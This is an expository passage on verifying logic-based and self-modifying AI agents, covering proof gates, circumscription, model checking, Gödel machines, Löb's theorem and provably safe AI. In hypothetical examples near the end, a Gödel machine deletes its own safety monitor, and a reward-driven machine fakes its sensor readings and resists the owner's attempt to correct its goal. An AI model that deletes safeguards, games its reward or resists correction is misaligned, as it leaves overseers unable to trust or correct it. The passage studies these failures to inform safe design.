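The soundness and gate theorems are ordinary correctness proofs of the form P, M ⊢ S, and engineers could realistically prove both. If the engine has to write out each derivation for a small checker, only the checker needs a proof, so the engine can be very large and contain many errors. Lean's kernel and CompCert's register-allocation checker already work this way. An operating-system kernel like seL4 could prevent other code from controlling the motors.

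Together, the soundness and gate theorems guarantee that whenever the agent performs an action, Safe(a) follows from its knowledge base. To conclude that the action is harmless, people also need two world assumptions, that the axioms are true at the time and that any action that counts as safe under them does no harm. In McCarthy's terms, both theorems are illocutionary, like the proof that his airport program clears a landing only after the right signal.

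An agent that never does anything satisfies both theorems, but doing nothing can be harmful. If a water heater is on and the agent must derive Safe(switch off) before switching it off, the heater stays on if the agent fails to find a derivation. The search may also never end, because no program can determine for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") whether it follows from given axioms. Designers would have to set a time limit, exempt some fallback action from the proof requirement, and argue separately that the fallback is safe.

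### A valid derivation of a harmful act

Suppose an agent of this kind runs the water heater and decides every 5 seconds whether to heat for another 5. Its knowledge base contains the world assumptions about the sensor, the rate of warming and the residual heat. The sensor reads 20, and the engine derives:

1. The sensor errs by at most 2 degrees, so the water is at most 22 °C.
2. The water warms by at most 1 degree a second, so heating adds at most 5 degrees.
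3. Residual heat adds at most another 5.
4. The water will not exceed 20 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 32 °C, which is below 90, so Safe(heat).

If the sensor is stuck at 20 °C while the water is at 85 °C, the water can reach 85 + 5 + 5 = 95 °C. Each step is valid and the gate works as designed, but the agent causes the harm because one axiom is false.

A second sensor would expose the fault, but it also creates a new danger. Suppose it correctly reads 85. By the same axiom about errors, the water is now at most 22 °C and at least 83 °C. The knowledge base also contains the harmless sentence that the water in the tank has one temperature at a time, so it contradicts itself. In classical logic, which mathematicians normally use, anything follows from a contradiction:

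1. The water is at most 22 °C (from the first sensor).
2. The water is not at most 22 °C (from the second sensor).
3. The water is at most 22 °C, or Safe(a). This follows from line 1, because adding an alternative cannot make a true statement false.
4. Safe(a). This follows from lines 2 and 3, because line 2 eliminates the first alternative.

Here a can be any action, such as heating the tank for an hour. The engine could also derive "not Safe(a)", but the gate checks only for Safe(a). The soundness theorem still holds, since every sentence follows from a contradictory knowledge base, just as every statement follows from a proof of False in Lean.

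An engine is quite likely to find such a derivation. Many automatic provers assume the opposite of what they are supposed to prove and search for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains one, the prover can find it and report success whichever action the agent is considering. Designers could have the agent check for contradictions before every decision, but no program can confirm in every case that a set of first-order sentences is free of them.

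### Logics that tolerate contradictions

In a *paraconsistent* logic, a contradiction does not imply every statement. One way to build such a logic is to drop the rule behind line 4, which infers B from "A or B" and "not A". But without that rule, an agent that knows the leak is in the hot pipe or the cold pipe, and finds that it is not in the cold pipe, could no longer conclude that it is in the hot one.

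Dropping the rule does not protect the tank either. The agent can no longer derive that heating for an hour is safe, but it can still use the first sensor alone to derive the ceiling of 32 °C and heat for 5 seconds. The designers could make the gate refuse any action for which the engine can derive both Safe(a) and its opposite. The gate would then rely on the engine not having derived the opposite, but the engine might just not have searched for long enough.

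In a *nonmonotonic* logic, new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. McCarthy's *Circumscription* describes one way to do this. Circumscribing a property means assuming that the only things that have it are those that must have it, given the stated facts. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, we can conclude by circumscription that there are no other blocks. If we add the fact that D is a block, that conclusion no longer follows.

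For the water heater, the designers would write that a sensor errs by at most 2 degrees unless it is faulty, and circumscribe "faulty". If the sensors read 20 and 85, at least one must be faulty, but the facts do not determine which. Similarly, in McCarthy's example, if all we know is that A or B is a block, we can conclude by circumscription that either A is the only block or B is. A cautious agent accepts only what is true whichever sensor is faulty. It cannot derive Safe(heat), because the water might be at 85, so it leaves the heater off.

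That is the right decision, but the agent now relies on a guess that nothing else is wrong. If limescale makes both sensors read 20, the agent assumes that neither is faulty because the readings agree, and it heats the tank. The soundness theorem is also weaker, because it now guarantees only that the engine's conclusions follow from the knowledge base and the assumption that the only faults are those the facts require.

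### The qualification problem

McCarthy developed circumscription because he could not write down all the conditions for an action to succeed. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy noted that a rule with many such conditions becomes almost impossible to apply, and that anyone can still think of another condition to add. He called this the *qualification problem*.

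McCarthy's longer example is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines giving it to a dunce, who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but it does not rule one out. After McCarthy excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When McCarthy tells him the proper solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

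McCarthy proposed writing that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribing "prevents". If no known fact implies a leak or a sea monster, the program concludes that there isn't one. Circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention the puzzle mentions everything relevant, but he wrote that on a real river bank it is only a "rule of conjecture". He did not think probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider a sea monster, let alone estimate how likely one is.

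Other researchers worked for decades on formal solutions to the qualification problem. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, found serious difficulties in the existing solutions and proposed another. Kartha (2001), in *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem*, combined a solution to it with one to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. Formal methods like these let engineers write shorter rules, but the knowledge base still lacks any obstacle that nobody has thought of.

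The consequences are more serious in safety problems than in river-crossing problems. A knowledge base might state that the heater goes off on command unless something prevents it. If the knowledge base omits the fact that a relay's contacts can weld together, the agent concludes that it can always switch the heater off, and therefore that switching it on is safe. The radar designers at Thule similarly overlooked the moon.

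Designers could reverse the default, so that an action counts as unsafe until the agent has ruled out every possible obstacle. But if there is always another possible obstacle, the agent will never act. A useful agent therefore has to assume that its list of obstacles is long enough, and the no-harm theorem depends on that assumption.

### A planner that refuses to delete files

Weld and Etzioni (1994), computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to build a prohibition on harm into a planning program. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Their main example was a software agent that follows an instruction to free up disk space by deleting irreplaceable documents.

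They considered requiring the agent to prove that each action is harmless before performing it, which is what the gate requires. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. Instead, they gave the planner constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), which forbid it to make C false if C was true at the start. One such constraint is

dont-disturb(file f is on tape, or file f still exists)

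Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. For example, deleting *paper.tex*, which has no backup, would violate a constraint against deleting files that aren't backed up. The planner can either copy the file to tape first or reject the deletion. The test is fast because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints.

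The test is fast partly because Weld and Etzioni simplified the world. They avoided the ramification problem, which is the problem of working out an action's indirect effects, by requiring whoever describes an action to list everything it changes, directly or indirectly. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that actions have entirely predictable effects, and that nobody else changes anything. The last assumption can fail on a real computer, where a colleague might erase the backup tape a minute before the agent deletes the file.

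Constraints of this kind can never contradict one another, since a plan that changes nothing satisfies them all. This is an advantage over ordinary rules, but it comes from judging every plan against the initial state. If the water is already at 95 °C when the agent receives its task, the constraint against exceeding 90 °C does not require it to cool the tank.

Weld and Etzioni also defined a weaker constraint, *restore*, which requires the agent to put things back when it has finished, for example by compressing files again after searching them. A user's order overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint. They offered much less on harm through inaction. They pointed out that an agent that has to prevent harm but lacks complete information might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

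### Robots that act only on proofs

Selmer Bringsjord, the logician who later accused Fetzer of refuting himself, proposed something much closer to the gate with Arkoudas and Bello in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). They wanted robots to perform only actions that the robots can prove permissible in a *deontic logic*, which has symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. People choose the ethical code. The robots must also perform every action that the code makes obligatory, as far as conflicts between obligations allow.

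The robot reasons from three sets of sentences. The first states the ethical code, such as which medical procedures are forbidden in which circumstances. The second contains general truths, such as the rule that if one moment is later than a second, and the second later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The third describes the robot's surroundings, including the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted the proofs to use natural steps that people can follow, and a human to be able to take over when the logic cannot settle a question.

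The argument for proof over testing was that a robot can pass every test and still fail the next day, whereas a proof guarantees its conclusion. A proof does guarantee that "this action is permissible" follows from the three sets of sentences. But people have to check by observation whether the floor plan is still accurate and whether the patient in bed 4 is the one in the records, and observation is as fallible as testing. If the records are wrong about who is in bed 4, a robot could give a drug to the wrong patient despite having a valid proof that the action was permissible.

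### Proving what an agent chooses

The most developed work on real programs deliberately leaves out effects in the world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argued in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) that the crucial thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it *believes* is unsafe. An agent "believes" a sentence if its program has stored it or can derive it. Their agents also have goals and plans, and a plan starts when the agent's beliefs meet its conditions.

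They used *model checking*, in which a tool searches all possible executions of a system for one that breaks a given rule. Their tool checks the program the agent actually runs. Whenever the agent requests sensor data, the tool tries every combination of inputs under consideration, so the researchers do not have to predict what the world will do.

| Agent | What they proved | Size of the check |
|---|---|---|
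| Rescue robot on a 3 × 3 grid | It believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty. | Not stated |
| Satellite whose thrusters never fail | If planning and flying both succeed, it eventually believes that it is holding its position. | 33 states, 10 seconds |
| Satellite with three thrusters that can fail | If planning succeeds, it eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | 16,609 states, 1 hour 19 minutes |
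| Leader of four satellites | If they all respond, then whenever it believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line. | 3,333 states, 1 hour 5 minutes |
| Cruise control for a car | It accelerates only if it believes that the car in front is a safe distance away. | Not stated |

The satellite software already worked in simulation and on physical test models, but model checking exposed cases the programmers had missed, such as a thruster reporting a fault again after the satellite had repaired it. The programmers then added plans to handle these cases.

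Fisher summarized the approach in the slides of a 2015 talk: "we verify not what system does, but what it tries to do". Dennis and colleagues gave several reasons for proving an agent's choices rather than their effects. An agent has a finite number of choices, but their effects in the world are typically infinite. A proof about effects also needs a model of the world, and the model's assumptions can be so deep in the code that even the people who built it don't notice them. Where engineers already trust the control system, the remaining question is whether the agent decides as a human pilot would, given the same information.

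Assumptions about the world can still be added afterwards, as the explicit premise W in the satisfaction argument S, W ⊢ R. For the rescue robot, the model checker showed that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The researchers then added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the human exactly when they share a square, the robot is always in the square where it believes itself to be, and the human stays still. With these, they proved that the robot finds the human. Without the assumption that the human stays still, the proof fails, because the human could keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

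The cruise control depends on a similar premise. Its belief that the distance is safe comes from a formula that other researchers had verified with KeYmaera, and Dennis and colleagues assumed that the calculation was correct. If the road were wetter than the formula allows for, the car could accelerate towards a collision and the theorem about its choices would still be true.

The checks included the case in which the driver appears to be braking and accelerating at the same time, as a faulty sensor might report. The agent does not derive arbitrary conclusions from this, because its program does not use the full power of classical logic. It looks for a plan whose conditions are met, and the plan for accelerating requires that the driver is not braking. An agent this simple avoids the problem of contradictions, but it can't reason as flexibly as a general intelligence would have to.

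The researchers' choice of which rule about beliefs to prove matters. An agent whose sensors are unplugged never believes that anything is unsafe, so it satisfies a rule against choosing what it believes to be unsafe. The cruise control obeys a stricter rule, under which it can accelerate only if it believes that accelerating is safe, and the gate's rule is strict in the same way. Under the stricter rule, an agent that doesn't know whether an action is safe can't take it.

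The researchers admit that the method is slow. It checks every combination of inputs. The single-lane cruise control has four yes-or-no inputs and so 16 combinations, but 40 such inputs would have more than a trillion. Nobody could check a general agent with a large knowledge base this way. A proof about the gate alone would not need to enumerate the inputs, because it would hold regardless of which sentences the knowledge base contained.

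More recent projects follow the same pattern. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker for robots in dangerous places, and gives as an example checking that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes newer work that adds time to deontic logic. Priya and Rao used automated theorem proving to evaluate systems that predict loan outcomes, as well as COMPAS, which estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith applied a related logic to an uncrewed aircraft. *Formal Raising* itself proposes to apply such checks throughout an AI's development and to explain how the system resolves conflicts between principles.

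### Defining harm

All these systems need somebody to define harm. For the water heater, harm can be defined as a temperature above 90 °C. Weld and Etzioni asked users to list what the agent must not disturb, but doubted whether this was the right way to represent harm. Bringsjord and colleagues left the choice to human overseers. A general agent would also have to consider harms to people's privacy, savings and freedom, and there is no agreed list of such harms.

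Risk complicates the definition further. Almost every useful action has some chance of hurting somebody, so an agent that had to prove there was no chance of harm could do almost nothing useful. Suppose the designers count an action as safe if its probability of causing harm is below one in a million. An agent that performs one action a second performs about 31.5 million in a year, so it could cause harm about 30 times a year without breaking its rule. A limit on the total risk would be better, but the agent would then have to track how much of that limit its earlier actions had used.

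Where some harm is unavoidable, a system can rank the options. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Under its rules, harm to people is worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The available landing sites may include an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. They model-checked every combination of these sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

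These checks test whether the rules are right. Dennis and Fisher distinguish them from proofs that a program follows its rules correctly, and one of their systems shows why both are necessary. They programmed a smart home with the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one.

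During a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The programmers had given "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. The total was +9, but the lights were a means to the evacuation and had a negative value, so the principle forbade turning them on and the house did not evacuate anyone.

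The programmers had implemented the principle correctly but missed what it implied. Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved these rules without noticing the problem, so they argue that such a system needs further verification even after its users have signed off on its values. The team could not agree on a solution at first, but now leans towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The lights themselves then have no negative value, so the principle permits the evacuation.

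The story also gives a good reason to write the axioms out. The programmers could trace the refusal to one condition and one number, argue about both, and propose a change to a single sentence. After an accident, investigators could also check each premise in the agent's derivation against the facts. An engineer who knows about limescale can object to the sentence "the sensor errs by at most 2 degrees" before anyone installs the heater.

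How much this helps with a general agent depends on the size of its knowledge base. At 30 seconds a sentence, one person working full-time would need about five years to read a million sentences. The smart home had only a handful of sentences, and each looked reasonable by itself. Reviewers would therefore have to test what the sentences imply together, as Dennis and Fisher did when they asked whether the agent evacuates in a fire, by day and by night.

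They would also have to repeat the tests whenever the agent learned something. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could store them as explicit rules, check itself against standard scenarios after each change, and raise an alarm if the new rules conflict with ordinary ethics. This works only if the agent cannot change the scenarios, the gate or the definition of "safe", and an agent able to rewrite its own code might change all of them.

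## Proofs by an agent about its own successors

A theorem about a logic-based agent's gate applies to the gate's current code. If the agent can rewrite that code, the theorem will still apply afterward only if every rewrite preserves the property it describes. People could check each rewrite, but an agent that improved itself quickly would soon make changes faster than they could check them. The alternative is to let the agent replace its code only after it has proved that the new code is better.

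### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the best-known design of this kind. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal sentences can refer to themselves. The machine's first program has two parts. One deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program that could replace some or all of the machine's code.
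2. It builds proofs line by line. Each new line has to be an axiom, an observation of the machine's own memory or a valid consequence of earlier lines.
3. It checks whether the last line is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher expected utility than continuing with the present program. Utility is a number that measures success, such as the total reward over the rest of the machine's life.
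4. If so, and if that time has not passed, the machine hands control to the candidate, which may overwrite the searcher too.

The axioms cover everything that appeared as a premise in earlier chapters of the verification debate.

| Axioms about | One of Schmidhuber's examples | Counterpart in the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware | The pointer to the next instruction rises by 1 at each step unless the program jumps. | M |
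| The initial code | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory start as 010. | P |
| The environment | Inputs follow some computable probability distribution. | W |
| Rewards and utility | The total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11. | The nearest thing to R |

The option of continuing the search includes every replacement the searcher might find later. Suppose a candidate is worth 12 units of utility, but a few more minutes of search would turn up one worth 15. Continuing is then worth almost 15, so the target theorem is false for the first candidate, and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concluded that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for another.

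A Gödel machine ignores any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt a faster program because it did well in tests. The machine could do the same only if its axioms about probability let it prove that good test results raise the expected utility of switching.

### A machine that deletes its own safeguard

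A false axiom can make a fixed agent do something harmful, as it did with the stuck sensor. In a Gödel machine, it can also make the agent remove the code that would have caught the mistake.

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the water heater using one sensor. Its first program includes a runtime monitor that reads a second sensor and cuts the power if the two readings differ by more than 4 degrees. The monitor's computing time reduces utility by 1 unit a year, and boiling the tank would reduce it by a million. An environment axiom states that each sensor errs by at most 2 degrees, which implies that the readings never differ by more than 4 and the monitor never cuts the power. The machine proves that deleting the monitor raises utility, and deletes it. When the first sensor later sticks at 20 degrees, the monitor is no longer there to cut the power.

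False hardware axioms have the same effect. If they state that a stored number stays the same until a program changes it, the machine can prove that checking its memory for flipped bits is a waste of time.

Schmidhuber acknowledged that "any physical hardware is error-prone", and suggested that a realistic version should treat its theorems as true only with some probability. Safety then depends on the probability estimates. If the axioms put the chance of a stuck sensor at 1 in 10 million a year, the monitor saves an expected 0.1 units a year, less than the machine gains by deleting it, so the machine still deletes it. If the real chance is 1 in 100, the monitor would have saved an expected 10,000 units a year.

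Probabilities do remove another danger. If an axiom rules out a sensor reading and the machine then observes it, the contradiction lets the machine prove the target theorem for any candidate. In the same way, two conflicting sensors let the logic-based agent prove any action safe. An axiom that gives the reading a probability of one in a million does not create a contradiction when the reading occurs.

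### Löb's theorem

It is much harder for a machine to approve a successor that will itself act on proofs. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal theory T with a mechanically checkable set of axioms and enough arithmetic to express facts about its own proofs. Let □A stand for the sentence "T proves A". Then:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

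The sentence □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. T can prove this only for sentences A that it also proves, though one might expect it to do so for every A. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only "when it already knows the answer".

The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. Gödel's technique for self-reference guarantees that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □A → A.

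1. Suppose, reasoning within T, that T proves L. Then T also proves □L → A, because the two are equivalent.
2. T also proves □L, because T can confirm any proof it has.
3. From these two results T proves A, and by the assumption A follows.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish □L → A within T. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and together with step 4 this gives A.

If A is the sentence 0 = 1, then □A → A amounts to "T is consistent". So a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

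### An agent and its successor

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced their 2013 draft. A *tiling* agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so the generations repeat like tiles.

The parent agent usually cannot predict everything its successor will do, especially if the successor is cleverer. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. People could not predict its exact moves, but they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. The parent likewise has to prove a general property that holds whatever its successor does.

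Suppose Agent 1 runs the water heater and performs an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It designs Agent 2, which follows the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster. Switching on Agent 2 is itself an action, so Agent 1 has to prove that it is safe. It reads Agent 2's code and reasons:

1. Agent 2 performs an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. So if Agent 2 performs b, then T proves Safe(b).
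3. So if Agent 2 performs b, then b is safe.

Step 3 needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, and a consistent T proves this only for actions it already proves safe. For example, heating for an hour would boil the tank. If the axioms are true, T does not prove this action safe, so Agent 2 will never perform it. But Agent 1 cannot show in T that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that T fails to prove one would also prove that T is consistent.

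If Agent 2 considers only proofs up to a fixed length, Agent 1 could run the whole search itself and look at the results. But it would then have done all of Agent 2's work, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited time and memory.

The difficulty also arises with agents that are not successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a machine that knows that another agent reasons perfectly within the same system. When the other agent reports a proof of A, the machine learns that A is provable but cannot infer A.

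The obstacle makes Agent 1 useless rather than dangerous, because the agent keeps the slower program. Schmidhuber correctly wrote that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, but Löb's theorem makes such a proof hard to find when the candidate will make its own decisions by proof. The designers are better placed than the agent because they may have reasons outside T for believing T's axioms.

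### What the partial repairs give up

One repair is a descending chain of theories. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axioms about T₁. An agent that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T, where the chain ends. An agent that started with T₁₀₀ and rewrote itself once a day would have to stop after 100 days, and each successor could prove less than its predecessor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

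The designers could also change the rule for acting. *Paradoxes of rational agency* considers letting the machine act on the knowledge that A is provable, without a proof of A. Agent 1 could then stop at step 2 and switch on its successor. It would not have proved that the result is safe, and the designers would have to rely on their confidence in T for the last inference.

A third possibility, which Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, is for self-modifying programs to accept only modifications that carry proofs. The proven property then holds through each accepted change, as the invariant of Hoare's loop holds through each pass. Because people reason about the property from outside the system, the system does not have to trust its own reasoning. The drawback of the simplest version is that the system may never rewrite its proof checker.

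Other researchers replaced certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, but it can know those probabilities only approximately. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to a relay being stuck, it can be certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, but not that it is exactly 0.7. No program can compute these probabilities.

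MIRI then turned to *logical uncertainty*, the question of how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved or refuted it. In 2016 its researchers described logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements, improves them as it runs, and learns to trust its own later estimates. The guarantees hold in the limit, so they do not show how good the estimates are at any particular time.

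*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that a heuristic estimator, which weighs arguments that fall short of proof, might be able to trust itself. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent. An estimator that assigned each of these results a probability near 1 could come to assign a probability near 1 to the consistency of ZFC as a whole. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. But the estimator would be relying on an argument that could turn out to be wrong.

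*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Its agents have strong evidence for each of their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something. They give up the general confidence in their own beliefs that Agent 1 wanted to extend to its successor.

The newest results concern agents that maximize expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong had noted that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but had not shown that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it received its evidence. Such an agent can approve a successor that it expects to do well, without a proof that every action will be safe.

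### What MIRI expected from proof

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, rejected critics' common belief that MIRI was promising an AI with a mathematical guarantee of good behaviour. His main examples came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that decrypting his system's messages without the key was as hard as factoring a large number, a problem assumed but not proved to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text the attacker had chosen. Researchers also broke a "provably secure" signature scheme and traced the failure to an error in a four-page proof.

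Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a specification of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, or that the proof is free of errors. He also did not expect anyone to verify a whole AGI. He mentioned the possibility of designing only the top control layer so that people could prove its properties, as in Fisher's work on autonomous agents.

MIRI hoped that proof would provide reliability over many steps. Muehlhauser quoted a 2005 message in which Yudkowsky wrote that if the system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure". If each step of an informal argument independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is 99 percent for ten steps but only about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. The risk of error accumulates in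 the same way for an agent that rewrites itself thousands of times. Proof can eliminate the separate errors, but every rewrite still relies on the same axioms, so a flaw in them could affect all the rewrites.

Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message as saying that a Friendly AI "might work" if people prove it correct and "definitely won't work" otherwise. His article supports the first half well but gives no comparable argument for the second. He reported that MIRI's staff avoided the phrase "provably Friendly" and that he could not find Yudkowsky using it. A year later he added several passages a reader had sent him, including one from 2008 with the words "provably correct Friendly AI". MIRI was therefore partly responsible for the misunderstanding.

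In a 2016 document for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI wrote that practical advanced AI systems will "almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic to study how any general intelligence could reason well when it cannot deduce everything, and hoped the theory would make real systems easier to understand.

### Keeping a goal and choosing one

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* defines the problem as building an agent that pursues "some goal" and very probably keeps pursuing the same goal after modifying itself. The definition does not require the goal to be good. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes reliable reasoning about future versions as only one aspect of aligning AI with human interests. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which sets out MIRI's research agenda,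 treats specifying values as a separate problem.

Schmidhuber's machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one. He meant this to reassure people who feared that the machine might adopt a bogus function with huge rewards. But the rule protects a badly chosen goal just as well. Suppose the designers reward the water heater's machine whenever the sensor *reading* is below 90. The machine may be able to prove that a successor which disconnects the sensor and supplies a constant reading of 20 will earn the full reward forever. If the owner then tries to replace the goal with one based on the water's actual temperature, the machine can prove that accepting the correction would lower its utility, and every later version can keep the original goal even while the water boils.

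## Proposals since 2023 to make AI safe by proof

A Gödel machine checks its own rewrites, so a false axiom can lead it to delete its safeguards. Newer proposals put the proof checker outside the AI, in software or hardware that the AI cannot change. The AI can then be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it supplies a proof before its code runs or its plans take effect.

### Hardware that refuses unproved code

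In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued that such systems are the only path to controllable AGI. They built on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification. The recipient verifies the proof with a small checker, much like a proof assistant's kernel. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker that takes only 300 lines of Python.

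They extended the idea to machines with *provably compliant hardware*, which would not operate without a proof. A graphics processor would run only proved code, and a drone would take off only with a proof that its flight was safe. AI could write the code and the proofs but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specifications.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and advertises the attack through social media bots. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesizer, the drones and the media platforms would each require a proof that the group could not supply.

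Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the deployed code will not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would then translate these into ordinary code that people could verify. This assumes that what networks learn can be written in a reasonably compact, readable form, as a logic-based AGI's knowledge would be from the start.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They note that computers have a finite number of states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

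That is correct for a computer the axioms describe completely, although the proof might be far too long to write down, but it is wrong for axioms about the world. Suppose the water heater's engineers leave out the premise that residual heat adds at most 5 degrees. They can no longer prove that the water stays below 90 °C, even if residual heat in the owner's tank adds only 5 degrees, because the remaining axioms allow a tank in which it adds 50.

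Tegmark and Omohundro also write that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This holds only if the proof's premises are true. Rowhammer attacks, for example, change stored bits in a way that the usual machine model rules out.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The following year Tegmark and Omohundro joined 15 other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

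Their terms differ from those of the reference model. The world model corresponds to W, together with M where it covers the hardware. The safety specification is a formal version of R, because it is about outcomes. For the water heater, it would be "the water never exceeds 90 °C", whereas S covers only readings and commands. The verifier therefore has to carry out both deductions, from the program to S and from S to R.

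Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | A weak version | A strong version | A version people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 4: a model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
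| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: a rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 5: parts that an AI writes and people audit |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised testing | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Level 5 for world models uses no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The heater's rule about readings and commands could meet that standard if the processor works, but "the water never exceeds 90 °C" could not, because the sensor sticks in some possible worlds.

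The AI itself can remain unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays well. A readable AI would still help with some specifications. They consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. A logic-based agent stores its beliefs as sentences, so people could prove that it follows such a rule, as Dennis and colleagues did for their satellites and cars. The agent's knowledge base could also serve as the world model, but then the agent and the verifier would share every false axiom.

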